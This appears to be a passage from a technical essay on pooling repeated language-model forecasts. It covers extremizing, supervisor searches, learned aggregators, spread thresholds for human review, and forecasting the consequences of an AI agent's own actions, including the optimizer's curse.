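How the supplier should adjust the forecast depends on where the spread comes from. If all five runs used the same articles, they have no separate evidence to combine, so the main argument for extremizing does not apply. Shrinkage then makes more sense, provided that past forecasts with a similar spread were too extreme. If the runs found different and unrelated reports that each raise the chance of a strike, extremizing is more reasonable. But if one run found a decisive report that the others missed, it is better for the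 supplier to read that report than to change α.

### Searching again

Applying a formula to the runs can't add evidence. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, only one run in five recognized that the site's static maps would be slow to change. Averaging the runs diluted that insight, but another search could have checked it.

Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster does this with a "supervisor", a language model that reads the reasoning from ten runs and identifies where they disagree. It then searches for information that could settle the disagreement, such as a base rate or a disputed fact. It gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast if the confidence is high and otherwise keeps the mean of the ten runs.

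The supervisor scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1140 for the mean of the ten forecasts. A language model that combined the ten without searching scored 0.1168, and one that had to choose one of the ten scored 0.1191. Alur and colleagues found that models asked to combine forecasts gave too much weight to outliers.

The supervisor could search and could also fall back on the mean, while the model without search could do neither. Some of the supervisor's advantage may therefore come from keeping the mean for most forecasts. A fair test would let the model without search fall back on the mean too.

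The supervisor's gain over the mean is only 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. They report the same score, 0.1076, for the extremized mean and for the complete system, which uses both the supervisor and extremizing, so the supervisor may add little once the forecasts have been extremized.

Murphy tried a similar method on ForecastBench and found that it did worse than a simple mean. A model saw the reasoning from five runs but not their probabilities, and it could search before giving its own forecast. Murphy doesn't mention a rule for falling back on the mean. A model that can't see the probabilities may also struggle to judge how far apart the runs are. The experiment was preliminary and Murphy gives no figures, so it is weaker evidence than the AIA result, but it suggests that the details of the method matter.

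Neither study reports whether the extra search helped more on questions where the runs' forecasts varied widely. If it did, the supplier could pay for it only on those questions. Comparing costs is difficult because researchers rarely publish them. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running the models.

The supplier could do the supervisor's job by hand, listing the facts on which the five runs differ, such as whether the union has prepared strike pay, and looking up the ones that could change its decision. It should keep the average unless it finds specific new information, because a fresh opinion based on the same articles would add only as much as one more run.

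### Training an aggregator

A company that makes thousands of forecasts can train a program to combine them. Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one, using ForecastBench forecasts from 70 combinations of models and prompts. They sorted these into 16 overlapping or separate comparison groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and learned a weight for each model from separate training data. The log-odds version of their method is

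log-odds of the pooled forecast = w₁ × log-odds of model 1 + w₂ × log-odds of model 2

The weights don't have to add up to 1. If both are 0.5, the result is the log-odds mean. If both are 0.8, the formula extremizes that mean by a factor of 1.6, and if both are 0.3, it shrinks it by a factor of 0.6. The training data therefore determine both how much to trust each model and whether to extremize or shrink their average.

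A simpler version that takes a weighted sum of the probabilities did best. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, and in all 16 the best pair came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the best pairs may have scored well partly by chance. Adding more models did not consistently improve the results.

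Learned weights can prevent a weak model from making the averaged forecast less accurate. Murphy found that adding forecasts from two weaker models to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with equal weights for all runs, lowered accuracy on ForecastBench. On the Metaculus set, adding Kimi K2 raised the logarithmic score from 34.6 to 37.1, but adding Gemini 3 Flash as well lowered it to 35.0.

A more flexible aggregator can respond to disagreement on a particular question, which fixed weights can't do. Peng and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Douven combined forecasts from fifteen language models using logistic regression and neural networks. Both methods beat the individual models and the standard ways of averaging. Douven then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and identified disagreement between the models as an important source of the gain.

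This suggests that disagreement can be a useful signal, but the result may not carry over to repeated runs of one model. With different models, an aggregator can learn that one of them is usually right about elections when it disagrees with the rest. The supplier's five runs have no lasting differences of this kind, since the run that gave 90% today could as easily give 50% tomorrow. An aggregator can therefore use only features that don't depend on the order of the runs, such as their mean, their spread and whether one lies far from the others.

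The regression with b and c is already a simple aggregator of this kind for repeated runs. With an added term for lone outliers, it could treat four runs of 95% and one of 20% differently from five evenly scattered runs with the same mean. Murphy's simpler rule can't make this distinction, so it would move the first set's log-odds mean from 89% to 65% even if the 20% came from a misread article.

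More flexible programs need more data. When Alur and colleagues learned a correction from the benchmark's own questions, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, scored 0.1097 and ordinary linear regression 0.1119. Both did worse than multiplying by √3, which required no training. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator avoids repeated runs by learning from a question's text and a single forecast. A developer who trains an aggregator should check that it beats both the plain mean and a fixed correction on later questions.

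### Passing the question to a person

A person's time usually costs far more than another run, so the supplier should first check whether the disagreement affects its decision. Suppose building up extra stock costs $30,000 and a strike without it would cost $100,000. The stock is worth buying if the chance of a strike is above 30%. All five runs and all the adjusted forecasts in the table are above that. A review would be useful only if it had a realistic chance of bringing the forecast below 30%.

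If the supplier needed a probability above 65% to act, they would buy the stock based on the extremized forecast of 71% but not based on the log-odds mean of 63%. This difference between methods is a much better reason to consult someone than the 19-point spread alone.

A company that makes many forecasts needs a general rule, such as sending every question with a spread above 10 points to an analyst. It can set the threshold using resolved questions that have both the model's runs and an analyst's forecast from the same date. It needs the analyst's forecasts because a person might not do better than the model on questions where the model's expected error is high.

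The table shows invented results for 1,000 resolved questions, divided into five equal groups by spread.

| Spread of five runs | Pooled forecast's Brier score | Analyst's Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 points | 0.060 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| 3 to 6 points | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 points | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| 10 to 15 points | 0.190 | 0.165 | 0.025 |
| Over 15 points | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.040 |

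Suppose a review costs $30, and the company values each 0.01 improvement in a forecast's Brier score at $10. A review then has to improve the score by at least 0.03 to be worth the cost, so the company would set the threshold at 15 points.

The data would not determine the threshold precisely. If the improvement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, each group's average has a standard error of about 0.011. The average improvement for spreads of 10 to 15 points could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.046, and a threshold of 10 points might be better. The company should check its threshold on later questions.

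A team that sends an analyst the forecasts whose runs disagree should also check that this works better than a rule that needs no extra runs, such as sending every forecast between 35% and 65%.

Some companies can't pass a question to another forecaster and can only decline to use the forecast. They could set a limit on the average error of the forecasts they keep, say a Brier score of 0.10. Suppose 400 past forecasts have a spread below a proposed threshold, and their Brier scores average 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.18. The standard error is 0.009, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 0.105, which is over the limit. To be reasonably sure of staying within it, the company would need a stricter threshold or more resolved questions.

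Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the company could run the model fifteen more times on each question near the threshold before paying for a review. At Murphy's price, the extra runs would cost less than $2 per question.

A threshold on spread will never catch a forecast like the 90% chance of contract approval, where all the runs made the same misreading. The company could send the analyst a small random sample of the forecasts whose runs agree. At $30 per review, checking 5% of 1,000 such forecasts would cost $1,500 and would show how often the runs agree on a mistake that a person can spot.

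## Applying the signal to the consequences of an agent's actions

Suppose the parts supplier also sells to 4,000 repair shops and has an AI agent, a language model that can carry out tasks such as sending email. The agent is considering emailing every shop to warn that a union strike could cause delays. The warning would bring in early orders, but it might drive some customers to a competitor. Before sending it, the agent forecasts that risk ten times.

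The arithmetic of repeated forecasts is the same when an agent forecasts the consequences of its own actions. But the tests of whether forecasts with a wide spread are less accurate used events that the forecaster could not influence. Applying their results to an agent's own actions is an inference, and several differences between the two cases weaken it.

### Forecasts that depend on an action

The agent needs to know what will happen if it sends the warning, which can differ from what usually happens after such warnings. Companies may mostly warn customers when the companies are already in trouble. A model trained on reports of these warnings could learn that they come before cancellations, even if the warnings themselves do no harm. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, give the example of negotiators who make concessions when they already expect a deal. Statisticians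 write P(Y | a) for the chance of outcome Y when someone happened to take action a, and P(Y | do(a)) for the chance of Y if the forecaster sets the action. If every run confuses these two probabilities in the same way, the runs will agree on a wrong forecast.

Jiang and Wang examined 113 works on systems that model other people or agents. The main evaluation measured a real person's response to an action selected by the system or experimenter in only nine of them, and only two of those nine scored a proper forecast of the response. None of the experiments in the 25 works on language models did so, although the search did not cover the whole field. In one of the two works that scored a forecast, a tutoring game, better predictions of learners' behavior went with a worse choice of teaching policy.

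In one proposed test, a negotiating assistant records two forecasts: the chance that the other person will accept if the assistant makes a concession, and the chance if it restates its offer. A coin toss then decides which message it sends, and the Brier score measures the error of the forecast for that message. If the assistant made several forecasts for each message before the toss, the same experiment would show whether their spread predicts error.

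The agent also lacks a resolution rule. If the question is whether the warning will "backfire," one run might estimate the chance of a single complaint and another the chance of a lost contract, so the spread would partly reflect the vague wording. The question could instead be whether any of the supplier's 20 largest customers will end its contract within 30 days.

Some customers might leave anyway, so the effect of the warning is the difference between the forecasts with and without it. If each forecast has independent noise of 5 percentage points, the difference has noise of about 7 points. Asking for both forecasts in the same run should reduce the noise in the difference, because some of it would affect both forecasts equally and cancel out.

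### Forecasts of the effects of interventions

Randomized trials provide good tests because researchers assign the action at random. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

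*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* gives a rare measure of how much forecasts of an action's consequences vary between runs. Models read the plans for economic trials and forecast the results in standard deviations of the outcome. GPT-6 Astra's average error on 862 questions was 0.098, but repeating the same request changed its forecasts by only 0.011 on average. If those changes follow a bell curve, scatter between runs accounts for less than 1% of the squared error. Sampling noise in the trials accounts for about two fifths of the squared error on the questions where that noise is known, so most of the rest must be error that the runs share.

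Each model also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range did so 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally came with larger errors. These results are more encouraging about models' stated uncertainty than what Dai and colleagues found with older models, but they are not evidence about spread, because each range comes from a single run. A wide range can also partly reflect a small trial with a noisy result.

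In another case, disagreement between models would have been a useful warning. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) studied a Swedish trial of a 200-krona payment for getting a COVID-19 vaccine. The payment raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 percentage points among the participants they had set aside for testing. Four models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The standard deviation of these estimates is 18 points, and their mean is 12 points too high.

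When the researchers instead trained the models on a pilot sample from the same trial, the estimates ranged from 1.6 to 2.8 points. The models now agreed because they had learned from the same people, in whom the difference was 1.6 points. All four estimates were below the measured effect, but that measurement was too imprecise to show that they were wrong.

The pilot-trained models were also the best at predicting which individuals would get vaccinated. Batistoni and colleagues point out that a 5-point effect changes the Brier score by only about 0.002, so a model can score well on outcomes and still misestimate the action's effect. Similarly, in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), a language model without information about the treatment predicted drug trial results better than a simpler model that had it, because the language model made better use of the other information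 about the trial. *ActTime* (2026) concludes from four simulated systems that accurate forecasts, accurate effect estimates and good decisions are related but not interchangeable.

The drug study also replaced the real treatment with an unrelated drug, and the language model's predicted effect shrank, as it should have. The supplier could run the same test on its agent by replacing the warning with a holiday greeting. If the forecast hardly changes, it depends mostly on the customers rather than the message.

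Simulations allow a still more direct test. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated worlds 1,000 times from the same starting point. This gave a close estimate of each event's true probability, so they could measure excess error. In an epidemic simulator, all 23 models they compared were better at forecasting infections under a vaccination campaign than a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

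The models did worse in a strategy game, where Lee and colleagues revealed one fact about the future and asked for a revised forecast. When the fact mattered, 86% to 94% of the revisions went in the right direction, but their sizes were so far off that the revised forecasts were, on average, no better than the originals. The researchers ran the models at their lowest available reasoning settings, so these results may understate what the models can do. Drawing several forecasts per question in such a simulator would show whether spread predicts excess error, without the noise of a single yes-or-no outcome.

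### Outcomes the agent never sees

If the agent sends only messages with a forecast risk below 20%, the supplier will never learn whether the rejected ones would have done harm. Similarly, an agent that rejects every action with a spread above 10 points collects no outcomes that could show whether this rule works.

Economists face this problem in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each option before someone chooses one. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always choosing the option with the best forecast does not reliably reward honest forecasting. A trader who finds one option hard to predict could forecast a terrible result for it, so that nobody chooses it and nobody can score the forecast. The standard remedy is to choose partly at random, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that this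 means sometimes taking an action that looks worse.

The agent could send a random 10% of the low-stakes messages it would otherwise reject. When checking calibration, the supplier would count the outcome of each of these messages ten times. Doing this with actions that might cause serious harm would be reckless.

Software developers can test risky actions on a copy of the system, which the supplier cannot do with its customers. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained a model to predict which other programs a code change would break. They restored a software system to the same state before trying each change and recorded what broke.

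### Rare harms

If a harm follows 1% of actions, a record of 500 actions will contain about five cases, far too few to compare forecasts with wide and narrow spreads. The Brier score is also insensitive to errors in small probabilities. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 5% adds only 0.0016 to the expected score, although the expected harm is five times what the forecast implies.

Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on 940 questions about rare events in a city-building game, each with a true probability of 5% or less. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the models' mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model did better than a constant forecast of 5%.

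This does not prove that the models exaggerate rare risks in general, because the researchers selected these questions for their low true probabilities. On such questions, even a calibrated forecaster who can't always tell rare events from common ones will give forecasts that are too high on average. But if an agent overestimates small risks in every run, it will turn down harmless actions, and the spread won't reveal the mistake.

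Models can also underestimate how large an outcome will be. Lee and colleagues asked 28 models to forecast historical measles outbreaks in US states, including a case count that the real number should exceed only 25% of the time. At 20 weeks, the real number exceeded it 82% of the time. An agent could therefore overestimate the chance of a rare harm but underestimate its size if the harm grows over time.

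### Harms that nobody named

The spread of forecasts for a named harm contains no information about harms missing from the list. Ten forecasts of customer losses can agree perfectly even though none of them accounts for the possibility that the email might reveal the shops' addresses to one another.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) tested how well agents can name outcomes themselves. The agents read real news from January to March 2026, replayed day by day, and forecast the answers to 330 questions, naming up to five possible answers to each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, ranked the right answer first 25% of the time. In 27% of the cases where its top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%. Listing the side effects of an action is probably harder, because in this test the agents were given the questions. The agents also could not change the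 events they forecast.

In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 responses to each action, grouped similar ones, and put those outside the main groups in a leftover category. They then trained a model to predict the main groups and their probabilities. Choosing actions with these predictions gave the best average result on 13 of 15 measures, but the other parties were language models, not people. The leftover category covers only responses that occurred in the simulations, and a response with a 2% chance would be missing from all 50 about 36% of the time.

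An agent misses some consequences of its actions because it doesn't know how things are connected. In Su and colleagues' experiments, a map of known dependencies between programs missed some breakages. On real software libraries, their trained model scored 0.198 at predicting breakages and the map alone scored 0.137, on a scale where 1 means finding every breakage with no false alarms.

An agent can check whether its runs have stopped finding new harms. Suppose ten runs each list possible harms, giving 40 entries in total, and eight of the harms appear on only one list. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, suggests that about 8/40, or 20%, of the entries on the next list will be new, so the agent should keep looking. A low figure would be less informative, because all the runs could overlook the same harm.

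### From forecast to decision

Suppose the warning would bring in $10,000 in early orders, and losing a large customer would cost $50,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no large customer would leave without the warning and that at most one would leave because of it. If the chance of losing one is p, the expected gain from sending the warning is

$10,000 − $50,000 × p

The agent should send it if p is below 20%.

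Suppose the ten runs average 15%, either because all ten give 15% or because five give 5% and five give 25%. If 15% is a calibrated probability in both cases, the expected gain is $2,500 either way, and the agent should send the warning. The spread by itself makes no difference to an agent that minimizes expected loss, because the average loss over two equally likely risks of 5% and 25% is the same as the loss at 15%.

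Spread matters if past outcomes show that probabilities from widely scattered runs need correcting. If such runs' forecasts of 15% have come true 25% of the time, the expected gain from sending the warning is −$2,500, so the agent should not send it.

A wide spread can also be a sign that more information is worth buying. Suppose the runs at 25% found a report that a competitor lost customers after a similar warning, and the runs at 5% did not. For $500, an employee can find out whether the report is relevant. The answer will change the forecast to 5% or 25%, with equal probability. At 5%, the agent sends the warning and expects to gain $7,500. At 25%, it doesn't send the warning and gains nothing. The average gain before paying the employee is $3,750, which is $1,250 more than without the check, so the check is worth the $500.

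As with the supplier's decision about stock, a check is useless if it can't change the choice, for example if the answer could only move the forecast to 12% or 18%. The example also assumes that both answers are equally likely, but an even split among the runs doesn't establish that. More runs would show how often the agent finds the report, but not whether the report is relevant.

Su and colleagues derive a rule for checks that reveal with certainty whether the harm would happen. For a benefit B, a loss L and a checking cost C, their rule amounts to checking if

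C < min(p(L − B), (1 − p)B)

The right side is the most that any check could be worth.

| Chance of losing a large customer | Expected gain from sending | Most a check could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9,500 | $400 |
| 5% | $7,500 | $2,000 |
| 15% | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| 20% | $0 | $8,000 |
| 25% | −$2,500 | $7,500 |
| 50% | −$15,000 | $5,000 |

A check is most valuable when the forecast is close to the 20% decision threshold. The spread can help the agent estimate how much of that maximum value a real check would provide, but only if the runs differ on something the check can resolve.

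Su and colleagues also used disagreement to choose which code changes to try when collecting training data. They favored changes to which three trained versions of their model gave different probabilities, and also applied two other criteria. With 100 training examples, the prediction score was 0.529 using this method and 0.399 using changes picked at random. With 360 examples, agents trained on random changes performed slightly better. The experiment did not separate the effect of disagreement from that of the other two criteria.

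Uncertainty matters more when an action affects thousands of people. If each of the 4,000 shops independently has a 5% chance of canceling, about 200 will cancel, and 300 cancellations would be extremely unlikely. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the supplier will lose about 40 shops or about 360. The average is still 200, but if losing 300 would bankrupt the supplier, the risk of bankruptcy is now about 50%. The agent should therefore forecast the chance of bankruptcy directly, not just the average number of cancellations.

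### Choosing the action that looks safest

An agent usually compares several actions, which introduces another error. Suppose it drafts ten versions of the warning, each with a true 20% chance of losing a large customer, and makes one forecast per version, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the version that looks safest will have a forecast risk of about 20 − 1.54 × 5, or 12.3%. The agent would expect to gain about $3,850 by sending it, but the true expected gain is zero.

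Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than expected, even when every estimate is correct on average, because the highest estimate is likely to be an overestimate. In a 2007 correction to their calculations, they confirm that this disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

Averaging five runs per version reduces the noise to 2.2 points and the gap to 3.4 points. The last column below adds an error of 5 points that is the same for every run of a version but differs between versions. For example, every run might fail to account for one draft sounding like an admission that the supplier can't fill its orders.

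| Runs per version | Apparent risk of the safest-looking version, random noise only | With shared error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 19.2% | 12.3% |

With 100 runs per version, the agent would know each long-run mean to within about half a point. The spread would make the forecasts look precise, but with shared error the safest-looking version would still be almost 8 points riskier than it seemed.

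Picking the action with the lowest forecast also favors actions whose forecasts are noisy. If ten versions are equally risky, but the forecasts for nine have noise of 2 points and those for the tenth have noise of 10, the tenth will look safest nearly 40% of the time.

The agent can remove the part of the gap that comes from random noise by using one set of runs to choose a version and a new set to estimate its risk. Econometricians use a similar method called cross-fitting, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) found to work best when the options are similar.

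Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction with the same form as Murphy's shrinkage model. The correction multiplies each forecast's distance from the average risk by α. In α, σ is still the noise of one run, but τ is now the standard deviation of the true risks across versions.

Suppose the average risk is 20% and τ is 5 points. A single forecast of 12% becomes 16% if its noise is 5 points, and 18.4% if its noise is 10 points.

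Spread is directly useful here as the estimate of σ. This use follows from the arithmetic, whether or not spread predicts errors on resolved questions. But the correction, like Murphy's model, covers only random noise. For the mean of five runs with noise of 5 points each, α is 0.83, and a forecast of 12% becomes 13.3%. If the runs also share an error of 5 points, α should be 0.45, which gives 16.4%. The agent can estimate the shared error only from the outcomes of similar past actions.
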